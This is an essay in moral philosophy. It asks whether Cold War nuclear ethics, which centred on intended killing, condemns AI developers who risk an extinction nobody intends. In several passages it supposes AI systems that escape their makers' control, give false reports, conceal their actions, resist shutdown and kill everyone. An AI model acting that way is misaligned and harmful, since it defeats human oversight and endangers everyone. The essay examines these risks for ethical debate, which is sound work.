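# Intended Killing and Unintended Catastrophe: Does Nuclear Ethics Apply to AI Extinction Risk?

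## The nuclear argument, the AI case and the difference between them

Nuclear ethics is the study of whether and when it is right to build nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, or use them. Christian moral theologians, most of them Catholic, did much of the most careful work in the field during the Cold War. Their main objection to nuclear strategy was that it meant deliberately killing ordinary people, or threatening to. In recent years, many AI researchers have come to fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The people building the technology do not want that to happen, so it is unclear how much of the older argument applies to them.

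### Two cases

Suppose an officer in wartime orders bombers to destroy an enemy city, believing that the enemy government will lose its will to fight once it has seen a whole city burn. The city has some factories, but they are not the reason for the raid. The raid goes as planned and kills a hundred thousand people, most of whom had no part in the war.

Suppose a laboratory trains a powerful AI system to carry out scientific research. Its managers hope for new medicines and large profits. They test the system, though less than some of their staff would like, and then release it. The system turns out to pursue aims that nobody intended. Its makers lose control of it, and it kills everyone, including the managers and their families.

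The officer has real counterparts. The American Jesuit John Ford wrote *The Morality of Obliteration Bombing* (1944) while the Allies were still bombing Germany, and he drew his description of the practice largely from what Allied leaders had told the press. The bombers now targeted a third to two thirds of a city's built-up area, deliberately including workers' homes, instead of a particular factory or bridge. Ford cited a report that the British bombing chief, Arthur Harris, based his technique on "de-housing" the German worker. He also cited the American general H. H. Arnold's statement that the Allied chiefs of staff had directed their air forces to undermine the morale of the German people. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War in 1945, was just as open about the atomic bomb. In his 1947 account, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he recalled expecting it to give Japan's rulers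 "exactly the kind of shock" that the Americans wanted.

The laboratory has no such counterpart, since nothing of the kind has happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chapter on "loss of control", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts cited there find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

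### The argument against the officer

The nuclear-era argument starts from the premise that killing innocent people on purpose is always wrong. Destroying a city to break an enemy's will kills innocent people on purpose, so it is wrong whatever the benefit.

"Innocent" here means "not harming", the sense the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave it in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour the American president who ordered the atomic bombings. The innocent are those who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight. A farmer is innocent even if soldiers may eat the wheat, but a soldier asleep in camp is not. The resulting rule, that nobody may deliberately attack people who take no part in the fighting, is called noncombatant immunity.

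Strategists found the argument hard to accept because of its last step. Anscombe granted that the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives under the conditions at the time, which she said the Allies had created by insisting on unconditional surrender. But she held that saving those lives did not answer the charge of murder. Catholic bishops took the same position. The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) called any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying entire cities with their populations "a crime against God and man himself". The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) repeated the condemnation and expressly denied that a good end, such as defending one's country, could justify such an act.

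The argument depends heavily on the words "on purpose". Anscombe observed that an air force that attacks munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as it can will still be certain to kill some innocent people, and she held that this is not murder. The dead might be as numerous as in a terror raid, but nobody chose their deaths as a means to anything. Without such a purpose, the argument as it stands does not reach its conclusion, and the laboratory's managers had no such purpose.

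Anscombe attached a warning to her example of the careful air force: "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". She printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that British bombers had broken the dykes of Zeeland and drowned the people living there. As she understood it, the aim was to trap some fleeing German troops. She thought the correspondent had a point, but she did not work out how careless a person must be for the killing to count as murder.

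### How everyone could die without anyone meaning it

Many imagined AI disasters do involve an intention to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorted scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans by whether such an intention lay behind them and, if so, whether it belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. They applied the test broadly. If a government sets out to kill some people and nearly everyone dies, they count the whole event as intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. A world war fought by automated drones would therefore involve intentional killing, as the officer's case does, and so would a terrorist's use of AI to design a plague. Nuclear ethics can be applied to both with little difficulty.

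The hard cases are those in which no human intends the deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm from people or machines. They consider extinction much harder to explain than severe disruption, because people live in many places and some would adapt, and they don't assign it a probability. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the sources of danger into deliberate misuse, accidents inside organisations, competitive pressure and AI systems that escape control. Each of the last three could lead to a catastrophe that no human intended.

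One is plain negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. For example, engineers might connect a new system to the internet for a routine trial without thinking to check whether it can copy itself onto other machines. It then does so, and they never get it back. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as organisational accidents, and they worry that AI developers might leak a dangerous system by mistake or suppress their own staff's concerns. Suppressing concerns is a different fault from negligence, because a manager who silences a warning has noticed the risk.

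Competition can lead to the same result even among people who notice everything. Two companies may each prefer to spend another year on testing, but each expects the other to release first and take the market. Neither waits, and one of the two systems proves lethal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as pressure to deploy unsafe AI even though doing so is in no one's best interest. Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower version in the only scenario they class as unintentional. In one region after another, landowners replace crops with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines because it pays better, until there is no longer enough food for people.

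The remaining possibility is that the AI itself intends the killing. From here on, a "misaligned system" means an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not want it to have. Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its business and rewards it for high reported profits. The system learns to pursue the reported figure, and anyone who might correct the figure or switch the system off is then in its way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown to carry on. Such a system might even aim at human deaths. Critch and Tsimerman would then call the killing intentional but attribute the intention to the AI, which would leave the makers' own state of mind unchanged.

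These routes easily overlap. In the opening case, a misaligned system does the killing, but the managers had cut the testing short, and they may well have done so because they feared a rival.

### From intended to unnoticed harm

Lawyers and theologians both grade a harm by the state of mind of the person who causes it. In a simple example, a contractor is about to blow up a disused warehouse, and there is a man inside.

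If the contractor presses the button to kill the man, the death is an intended effect, which is a result that a person aims at. It makes no difference whether the contractor hates him and wants him dead for its own sake or needs him dead to collect on an insurance policy. Theologians count a chosen means as intended just as much as a goal. If the contractor only wants the building gone but presses the button knowing that the man is asleep inside, the death is a foreseen effect, which the contractor expects but does not aim at. If the contractor has heard that people sometimes sleep there and does not look, the death is a risked effect, which a person knows may follow without being certain that it will. If it never occurs to the contractor that anybody could be in the building, the harm is unnoticed.

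The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, ranks mental states in a similar way. A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is their conscious object, and *knowingly* when they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and *negligently* when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

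The two ladders do not match exactly at the bottom. Taking a risk is not a fault in itself, since even driving and surgery carry risks. Ignoring a risk is reckless only if the risk is substantial and unjustified, and ignoring it departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Overlooking a risk is negligent only if a careful person would have noticed it. Both charges depend on the idea of due care, the precautions that someone doing a dangerous thing owes to those it may harm. A contractor who searched the warehouse properly but missed a man hidden under the floor is neither reckless nor negligent.

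Theology and law also draw their main lines in different places. Nuclear ethics absolutely prohibits intended harm but leaves room to argue that harm that was only foreseen can be excused. The *Model Penal Code* sets a much lower default threshold for guilt. When a statute does not specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough, but negligence is not.

A government that threatens to destroy cities if attacked may have a conditional intention, a settled will to do something if a stated condition is met, even if it never destroys one. The American bishops treated this as a real intention. They taught that a strategy of deterrence may not include the intention to use nuclear weapons indiscriminately or out of all proportion, even to save one's own life. The *Model Penal Code* likewise counts a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent.

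The officer stands at the top of the scale, because the raid was meant to shock the government and would have failed if everyone in the city had walked away unhurt. The laboratory's managers did not intend deaths, since they would have got what they wanted if everyone had survived the release. They do not have a conditional intention either, because there is no condition under which they mean to kill anybody. Nor did they foresee the deaths in the strict sense, since they did not think them certain or nearly certain. The deaths were therefore risked if the managers knew of the danger, and unnoticed if they did not.

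### The 2023 statement

Some of what the heads of real laboratories know is on record. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Leaders from Meta had not signed. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, reported 350 signatories and quoted the center as saying it had kept the statement short to open up discussion of a danger people find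 difficult to voice.

Someone who has signed that sentence can hardly claim later that they never considered the possibility. This moves the leading laboratories up from unnoticed harm to risked harm, at least for the danger in general. It does not settle whether any particular release is reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk in one's own conduct, and a chief executive may believe that AI could end humanity while sincerely believing that this year's system will not.

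The statement doesn't help with the moral question, because it compares AI with nuclear war in size. The headline of the press release put AI "on scale with" nuclear war. The statement also lists pandemics, which can start when a virus passes from animals to people, without anyone committing a crime. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay by a Catholic priest and doctoral student at Durham University, groups nuclear war with unaligned AI because human beings would bring both on themselves. That is closer to ethics, but it still leaves out whether they would do it on purpose. One can accept that the two dangers are equally large and equally man-made and still think that the officer is a murderer and the laboratory's managers are not.

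### What might be said about the laboratory

The Cold War theologians were not writing about AI, so using their work to judge AI laboratories means extending it, which can be done in several ways.

The most restrictive view holds that the prohibition does not transfer at all. It forbids aiming at innocent deaths, and the managers aimed at none, so any wrong they did must be of a different kind. Someone may reply that the same theologians also objected to gambling with the lives of whole peoples, and that this objection applies to the AI case even if the ban on intentional killing does not.

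Another approach is to judge the cases by the principle of double effect, which holds that an act with a bad side effect can be permissible if nobody intends the harm and there is a proportionate reason for accepting it, meaning a good that outweighs it. This approach need not excuse the managers. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, comes closer than other work to making this exact comparison, and argues that an extinction nobody intended could still be gravely wrong for lack of due care.

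Alternatively, the moral question may be whether the managers were reckless. That depends on how large the risk was, whether anything justified it and how carefully they handled it, while their good intentions matter little. One could also reject all of these views and locate the wrong in the race between laboratories, which gives each competitor a reason to take risks that it would not take alone.

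## The view that the nuclear prohibition rests on intention and does not carry over

Someone can hold the strict view, that the nuclear prohibition does not cover an AI laboratory, and still disapprove of the laboratory. They are claiming only that the nuclear argument never depended on how large or how likely a disaster was. Together, the theologians and philosophers who developed that argument give a fairly exact account of what it means to kill intentionally.

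### Ford on the German cities

Ford wrote for fellow theologians who already agreed that killing the innocent directly is always wrong, so he did not defend that premise. He had to show that most people in an industrial country at war were still innocent and that the bombers were killing them directly.

Defenders of the bombing claimed that in a modern war the whole nation fights. Ford replied with a long list of people who would then be fair targets, including piano tuners, nuns, hospital patients and children of seven. He estimated that at least three quarters of American civilians did nothing close enough to the fighting to count as combatants. Even in the Boston area, which he took as a typical centre of industry, only about 300,000 of 1.8 million people did essential war work. He could not say exactly where munitions workers belonged, but he did not need to, because the bombing went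 past any reasonable line.

Showing that the killing was direct was harder. A defender of the bombing could appeal to double effect and say that the bombers aimed at German industry and merely accepted the deaths. Ford thought this amounted to telling the strategist to "let go his bombs, but withhold his intention". He doubted that anyone could honestly withhold that intention while bombing a house with a family inside. His better argument started from the Allies' stated goal of undermining German morale. Civilians lose morale mainly because the raids may kill or maim them, so a planner who intends the terror also intends the injuries and deaths that produce it.

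On that argument, one can test for intention without knowing what anyone was thinking, by asking whether the deaths help the plan succeed. They do in Ford's case, because they create the fear that is supposed to end the war, but they do not help the laboratory's plan.

Ford's doubt about the house and the family is harder to limit. He thought that anyone judging intention should also consider how immediate and inevitable the deaths are, and how their scale compares with the good result. If a developer were practically certain that releasing a system would kill everyone, Ford might well have dismissed "I did not intend it" as playing with words. The ban would then cover that developer, but still not the managers in the opening case, who thought the disaster far from certain.

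### Anscombe on means and side effects

Anscombe called the atomic bombings murder because the Americans had chosen to kill the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a means of ending the war. She contrasted the rule against such killing with the Queensberry Rules of boxing, which a fighter may drop once the opponent does. The ban on murder does not rest on an agreement, so an enemy's crimes cannot cancel it. She added that if an attacker can reach a target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people, he cannot very well call their deaths accidental.

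Anscombe's later essay "War and Murder" (1961), which Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* reproduces at length, explains why the ban needs a distinction between intended and foreseen effects. Suppose a tyrant will shoot a prisoner unless you shoot a child. If you are as responsible for what you foresee as for what you intend, then refusing makes you the prisoner's murderer. Both choices are then murder, and you can only compare the number of deaths. The doctrine of double effect preserves the absolute ban by denying that the person who refuses is a murderer.

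Anscombe also thought that people had abused the principle since the seventeenth century by treating an intention as an inner act that one can produce at will. A person could then make almost anything lawful by telling himself that he really meant to do something else. One doctrine of the time let a servant hold the ladder for a criminal master, provided the servant was only trying to keep his job. She thought the devout bomber reasons the same way when he tells himself that the deaths in the city are accidental, when in fact he intends the means he has chosen. Feser (2025), summarising her views on war, notes that she thought people more often err by rationalising unjust violence than by condemning all violence.

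People often charge that an AI developer who foresees a chance of extinction and goes ahead is no better than a bomber. If this charge rests on the view that foreseeing deaths and aiming at them are morally the same, it undermines the ban on intended killing on which it also depends, because an officer could then defend a bombing raid by counting the lives it saved. A strict theologian therefore has good reason, apart from any sympathy for AI developers, to leave AI development outside the ban.

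### Ramsey on love of neighbour

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist who taught at Princeton, gave noncombatant immunity a Protestant foundation in *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961) and *The Just War* (1968). He started from the duty to love one's neighbour. If the Good Samaritan had arrived while the robbers were still beating the traveller, that duty might have required him to use force against them, but it would never have allowed him to hurt the robbers' children. Ramsey concluded that a Christian cannot accept the permission to fight without also accepting the immunity of people who are not fighting, because both come from that duty.

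Ramsey called the resulting rule the principle of discrimination. He kept it separate from the principle of proportion, which concerns how much unintended harm a military gain can justify. A raid aimed only at soldiers satisfies discrimination, but it may still be wrong if it kills too many bystanders. By Ramsey's principles, an AI laboratory is not guilty of indiscriminate attack, since it attacks nobody, but whether the risk it creates is proportionate remains an open question.

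Ramsey also used an example to show what is wrong with holding civilians hostage. He imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads, because every driver has discovered a baby tied to the front bumper. The drivers take great care and every baby gets home safely. Ramsey held that this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly.

### From using the bomb to threatening it

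The babies on the bumpers suggest that a threat can be wrong even if nobody comes to harm, but they do not explain why. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, worked out the fullest explanation. Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, had already published a short version with Boyle's help. Tollefsen (2022), in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, restated it after the war in Ukraine had revived the fear of a nuclear exchange. The argument runs as follows:

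1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately.
2. If it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend to do it.
3. This remains true if the intention depends on a condition, even one that the person hopes will never arise.
4. Nuclear deterrence, as the United States practised it, included an intention to kill innocent people if the Soviet Union attacked.
5. So it was wrong to maintain the deterrent, even if nobody ever fired it.

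Ford, Anscombe and Ramsey shared the first premise. For the second, Tollefsen gives the example of a student who intends to cheat in an exam and has already done something wrong, even if the school then cancels the exam. For the third, he describes a bank robber who sincerely hopes that no guard will appear but intends to shoot one who does. Grisez used the example of a terrorist with a bomb who would much prefer to have his demands met. The Catholic theologian Richard McCormick illustrated the traditional idea with a man who says he will commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis, and who is morally already an adulterer.

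The fourth premise concerns American policy, and Grisez supported it with official documents. The military posture statement of the time promised retaliation "focused on Soviet values", and he explained that strategists used "values" to mean people and property as distinct from armed forces. A review of the 1987 book in The New York Review of Books described the policy as "city swapping", in which Moscow was hostage for New York and Kiev for Chicago, with total retaliation if full-scale nuclear war came. When the American bishops were drafting their letter on war, the president's national security adviser assured them that the United States did not target civilian populations "as such". Finnis, Boyle and Grisez considered this assurance sophistry. Grisez argued that even if every missile pointed at a military base, the threat would work because of the millions who would die, so their deaths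 were part of what the policy's makers chose.

Philosophers have mostly attacked the second and third premises. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, pointed out that an apparently evil intention to retaliate may prevent a serious crime without harming anyone. David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* (1984) sets out the resulting paradox. It seems right to form the intention if that is the best way to prevent an attack, but wrong to carry it out once the attack has come and retaliation would only add useless deaths. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejected the argument from conditional intention but believed there were other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

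The disagreement is about what makes an intention right or wrong. Kavka's point has force if we should judge an intention by the effects of having it, since a successful deterrent has very good effects. Grisez thought we should judge the choice itself. On his view, someone who has decided to kill millions under a certain condition has already set their will against those people's lives, and only luck determines whether the condition arises. The bank robber example makes this plausible, though the robber has no good purpose to weigh against the intention. The harder question is whether a good enough purpose can justify such an intention, and the strict view holds that none can.

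Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, admired the 1987 book but thought it wrong. He argued that it confuses the principle of discrimination, which developed historically and for prudential reasons, with the absolute command not to slay the innocent. If he was right, the rule may be more flexible in war than the book claims. That would help the officer or the deterring government, but it would make no difference to the laboratory, because even the most rigid form of the rule does not apply to it.

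### Could the threat be a bluff?

A government might avoid the fourth premise by secretly deciding never to fire. The threat would still frighten the enemy, but nobody at the top would intend to kill anyone. The idea is not far-fetched. Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would have no reason, even a selfish one, to strike back. Grisez allowed that President Reagan and a few people close to him might already have made such a decision, and said it would be to their personal credit.

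He and his colleagues still thought the reply failed, because a president does not run a deterrent alone. The crew of a missile submarine must be ready to fire on order. They do not know that the president is bluffing, and if they did, others would soon find out. A leader who bluffs therefore needs thousands of other people to hold the murderous intention on the leader's behalf. Grisez added that the public policy remains a commitment to kill, whatever its leaders have privately decided, and that citizens share in that commitment unless they reject it.

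The point about the crews seems decisive against any deterrent that depends on people to launch it. The point about citizens is weaker, since many people have only a hazy idea of what their government has threatened and may never have chosen anything. The reply also has a version without deceit, in which a state keeps the weapons, makes no threat, and relies on its enemies to wonder what it might do. Grisez thought this might have helped before the United States adopted its policy. By 1982 the country had an explicit threat in place, and he wanted to know how it could replace that threat with a deterrent free of murderous intent.

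Some of the most committed defenders of deterrence rejected bluffing too. *On Nuclear Deterrence* (Wicker, 2012) describes the views of Michael Quinlan, a devout Catholic who oversaw policy at the British Ministry of Defence. Quinlan insisted that a country has no deterrent unless it is prepared to use its nuclear weapons. He also accepted that killing innocent people intentionally is absolutely wrong, so he needed another way to reconcile deterrence with that prohibition.

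### Could unintended deaths do the deterring?

In the 1960s Ramsey proposed that a state could avoid violating the prohibition by aiming only at military targets. A nuclear strike on missile bases and airfields would kill a great many civilians whom nobody was trying to kill, and Ramsey thought the prospect of those deaths would be enough to deter an enemy. The state could then threaten only what it might lawfully do. Quinlan likewise classed the civilian deaths as side effects.

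Michael Walzer objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that strikes on military targets would play no part in Ramsey's strategy if they killed few civilians, so it is odd to call the deaths collateral. Grisez stated the underlying principle that destruction which looks like a side effect is part of what one is morally doing if it is essential to one's purpose. Wicker added that Quinlan had defined the forbidden kind of attack too narrowly, as one in which the attacker positively desires the harm, since a bomber may regret every death and still intend it.

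Ramsey's position is stronger than these objections suggest, because threatening and firing are separate acts. Suppose a couple build a high wall for privacy and are pleased that burglars fear falling off it. They benefit from the danger, but they do not intend anyone to fall. Similarly, a general who fires at an airfield after deterrence has failed gains nothing from the deaths in the next village. Whether this defence works depends on how the state chose its weapons and targets. If it picked an airfield next to a city over an equally useful one in the desert because deaths in the city would frighten the enemy more, it was counting on those deaths from the start.

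Tollefsen thinks the policy would be wrong even if the intention behind it were acceptable. Drawing on the American bishops' 1983 letter, he argues that radiation and the damage to land and future generations would be out of all proportion to any military gain. If so, it is unreasonable to accept those effects even conditionally. This argument rests on a judgement about how much unintended harm a good purpose can justify, rather than on intention, and a similar judgement could be made about AI.

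### A ban that takes no account of probability

None of the five steps involves a probability, so the argument would rule out even a deterrent that kept the peace for a thousand years and was never used. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez expected that a disarmed West would at best have to defer to the Soviet Union as Finland did, and at worst share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia, but they thought it should disarm anyway. Grisez's motto was "Better anything than mortal sin". Tollefsen is less comfortable with the result. He concedes that giving up the ultimate deterrent looks like giving in to the bully who has nuclear weapons, and he leaves the difficulty unresolved.

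Suppose a laboratory releases a system with a one in ten chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected death toll is eight hundred million, while the deterrent that never fails kills nobody. Yet the ban condemns the deterrent and not the laboratory. This would still be so if the risk were one in three, or if the managers were greedy. The ban would apply to them only if the deaths were part of what they were trying to bring about or, on Ford's looser account of intention, if the deaths were so certain that nobody could honestly deny intending them.

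Some readers will take this as proof that the ban is flawed, and whether intention affects the wrongness of an act is a large question in its own right. A defender can answer that the ban picks out one kind of act that people must not do and was never meant to rank dangers, so an act outside that kind can be far more dangerous than one within it. That seems to be what Ford, Anscombe and the others were arguing, so anyone who wants to condemn the laboratory needs a different argument.

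### Other charges against the developer

The strict writers held that acts outside the ban could still be wrong. In "War and Murder" Anscombe wrote that the absolute prohibitions "by no means exhaust" Christian ethics, and that in a large area people must decide what is just partly by weighing consequences prudently. Ford thought obliteration bombing would be wrong even if the bombers intended no deaths, because it killed hundreds of thousands of people for certain and at once, while the promised shortening of the war was speculative. He added that if the practice became generally legitimate, any future enemy could claim the same right.

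Anscombe went further and held that some unintended killings are murder. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reconstructed her theory from her published and unpublished writings. Anscombe placed the intentional killing of the innocent in the "hard core" of murder and described a surrounding "penumbra" of unintended killings that show a callous disregard for life. One example is a man who burns down a house for the insurance money without caring whether anyone is inside. Another is Euthyphro's father in Plato's dialogue, who left a bound labourer in the cold and let him die. On her account, a person who could and should have discovered a danger, but was too careless to do so, is voluntarily ignorant and must answer for the result.

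Other unintended killings are plainly not murder. Anscombe imagined a man driving a bomb out of town just before it explodes. A police officer who doesn't know about the bomb jumps onto the car, and the driver, unable to see, swerves to shake the police officer off. The police officer falls into the traffic and dies. The driver can say that many people would otherwise have been killed, and no one would charge him with murder. That kind of answer is worthless in the hard core of murder, so the officer who burns a city cannot give it. The laboratory's managers can at least try, by pointing to the medicines they hoped to develop or to a worse system that a rival would have released. They would then have to show that their answer was true and good enough.

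There is no sharp line between unintended killings that count as murder and those that do not. Anscombe suggested at one point that an act is murderous if the nature of the case makes death very likely. Stuchlik objects that this would condemn many attacks on military targets that the doctrine of double effect has traditionally allowed. If Anscombe's suggestion is correct, a developer who was almost sure of disaster would be a murderer even without intending to kill anyone. At lower risks, whether the developer was a murderer would depend on how callous they had been.

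The second and third steps of the argument against deterrence also apply to laboratories, because they concern wrongful acts in general and not only killing, although Finnis, Boyle and Grisez did not use them that way. Suppose a company's board resolves to release its system without finishing the safety tests if a competitor gets within a month of releasing a comparable one, and that such a release would be reckless. The board then already has a wrongful conditional intention, even if the competitor falls behind and the company completes every test. Its fault is less grave than the deterring government's because it has not resolved to kill anyone. But the fact that nothing happened does not excuse the board, just as the school's cancelling the exam does not excuse the student.

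### Where someone does intend the harm

Some uses of AI clearly fall under the ban. If a commander sends a swarm of autonomous drones to kill the people of a city, the ban applies even though software picks the individual victims. Ford's strategists did not know the names of the people under their bombs either. If the commander sends the drones after soldiers and they kill civilians by mistake, the judgment depends on how carefully the commander tested them and how many mistakes the commander was prepared to accept. The ban applies again if the commander sets the drones to make many such mistakes because the fear is useful.

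The intention behind nuclear retaliation is harder to locate when a machine carries it out. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker. A fully automatic successor would need no crew with a murderous intention. But the people who switched it on would have that intention, because they would have arranged for innocent people to die if a certain event occurred. Anscombe mentioned a man whom a court had acquitted after he set a lethal booby trap to kill a thief in his absence. She thought that he had aimed at killing, even though he was elsewhere when the trap went off.

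Automation also provides the best case for the bluff. Suppose a president announces that an AI system will retaliate automatically, but has secretly had an engineer disconnect it. No submarine crew has to be ready to fire, and the president and the engineer, the only people who know the truth, intend no killing. Grisez would presumably still object that the officials and voters who support the system in good faith are supporting a plan to kill millions. That objection has some force, but much less than the one about the crews. If the machine is instead connected and launches because of a fault, nobody intended that particular launch, but the people who armed it had already done wrong by doing so.

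Some people would welcome humanity's replacement by machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988), and later recommended that people give them every advantage and eventually bow out. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Neither proposed killing anyone. If people had fewer children while machines took over more of the world's work, machines could replace humanity without anyone being killed, and a ban on killing would not apply.

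The prohibition would apply to someone who built a system to destroy humanity and make room for something better. The case is less clear for a developer who releases a dangerous system for ordinary commercial reasons but would be rather pleased if it replaced us. This developer intends the deaths if, on learning that everyone was going to survive, they would go back and change the design, but not if they would carry on regardless. A developer who only hopes for the deaths is still open to criticism. Anscombe's list of condemned doctrines included the idea that a man may rejoice at a parent's death so long as he is thinking of the gain to himself.

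### Deterring a rival's AI project

States might also use deterrence to control AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. If one state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none has much reason to try.

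The sabotage would come in stages. A rival would begin by spying and might then secretly spoil the system's training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the project's power supply or cooling, and then bomb the data centres, though the three thought bombing would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, they wrote, states might turn to wider hostilities or threaten things unrelated to AI. They also recommended building data centres far from cities.

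By Ford's test, any deaths at most of these stages would fairly clearly be side effects. The saboteur wants the computers to stop working, and an empty building would serve just as well as one full of technicians. In city swapping, by contrast, an empty city would have been useless as a hostage. The attacker would still have to keep deaths as few as possible and justify them by the danger averted. The state also does not need to bluff, because it can sincerely intend everything it threatens. Whether a state may attack a country that has attacked nobody is a separate and difficult question about just cause.

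The answer changes if the attacker relies on people's suffering. A strike on a power station that also supplies hospitals may be intended only to disable the data centre. But if the planners choose that station because patients will die and the public will demand an end to the project, they are doing what Ford accused the Allies of doing. A campaign to murder a rival's researchers would raise the same problem, at least if the researchers count as innocent in Anscombe's sense. Their innocence might be disputed if they were building a weapon, but hardly if they were building a commercial product.

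The last resort is the most troubling part of the scheme. Wider hostilities between nuclear powers may lead to nuclear threats, and Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's arguments about those threats apply again. A state could try to avoid this by promising to attack only the data centres. But a country that has just lost its most valuable project will want to retaliate, and the saboteur may be counting on its own nuclear weapons to prevent that. If so, the sabotage plan depends on a conditional intention to destroy cities, even though nobody involved mentions it.

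## The view that nuclear theology also condemned gambling with lives

Moral theologians objected to nuclear weapons because governments planned to kill innocent people on purpose, and also because some nuclear policies put too many people in too much danger, whatever the policymakers intended. The second objection fits the AI laboratory much better, since it can apply even if nobody wants anyone to die. But the theologians stated it less precisely than the ban on intended killing, and they disagreed about how much it condemned.

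### The first nuclear shot

Suppose Soviet tanks are pouring into West Germany and the Western allies are losing. A commander fires one small nuclear warhead at a column of tanks on an empty heath, killing only soldiers. The ban on attacking noncombatants does not apply, and the shot may even look proportionate if it stops the advance.

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops condemned such a shot in its 1983 letter. The bishops could not think of any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale". They feared escalation. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle probably could not keep strict control. Each side would fire more weapons and widen its targets beyond military ones, and civilian deaths would rise enormously. The bishops concluded that this danger was great enough to make any first use wrong.

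The commander in this story wants to stop the tanks and hopes the fighting will end there. He does not want a general nuclear war. The deaths in such a war are a risked effect of his shot, and the bishops held that risking them was enough to make the shot wrong. Of the judgements in the letter, this one applies most closely to the AI laboratory.

The bishops admitted that the policy debate over whether a nuclear war would stay limited was inconclusive, and that everyone in it was guessing how people would behave. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, and whether they could make very precise decisions under stress with only fragments of information. They also asked what would prevent a computer error in the middle of an exchange, given the accidents that had already happened in peacetime. Until someone answered these questions satisfactorily, the bishops left the burden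 of proof with those who believed that limits would hold. They described the first use of a nuclear weapon as entry into a world "where we have no experience of control", and said that nobody was justified in exposing the human community to that risk.

A theologian could argue similarly that nobody has experience of controlling an AI system far more capable than its makers, so the people who propose to build one should have to show that they can control it. A developer might correctly object that the bishops thought the disaster likely, not just possible. They wrote of "the overwhelming probability that major nuclear exchange would have no limits", and they thought the chances of containing even a small exchange were remote. They might have judged a one in a hundred chance differently, and they named no figure at which a risk becomes acceptable. Unlike a developer releasing research software,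 the commander is also doing something that already needs a special justification, because he is using a kind of weapon that no one had used in war since 1945.

### Sixty targets in Moscow

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez dismissed the official assurance that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. The bishops accepted that the assurance met the demand for noncombatant immunity, at least in principle, but argued that this was not enough.

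The bishops had learned that the American targeting plan listed 60 military targets inside the city of Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union. Modern bases and factories stand among people's homes, so striking them would kill a horrendous number of civilians. The officials agreed that any substantial exchange would kill almost as many people as targeting the cities themselves. The bishops therefore applied the principle of proportionality and concluded that such a strike could be wrong "even though not intentionally indiscriminate". They called it morally inadequate to judge a policy only by whether it respects noncombatant immunity. They said that only a perverted policy or moral casuistry could defend a weapon that "unintentionally" killed "a million innocent people" because they lived near a military target.

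This shows that the bishops would not have excused a laboratory merely because its managers meant no harm. But anyone who fires at sixty targets in a city as crowded as Moscow knows that a vast number of people will die, even if everything goes to plan. The laboratory kills people only if something goes wrong, so the shot on the heath is a better precedent than the attack on Moscow.

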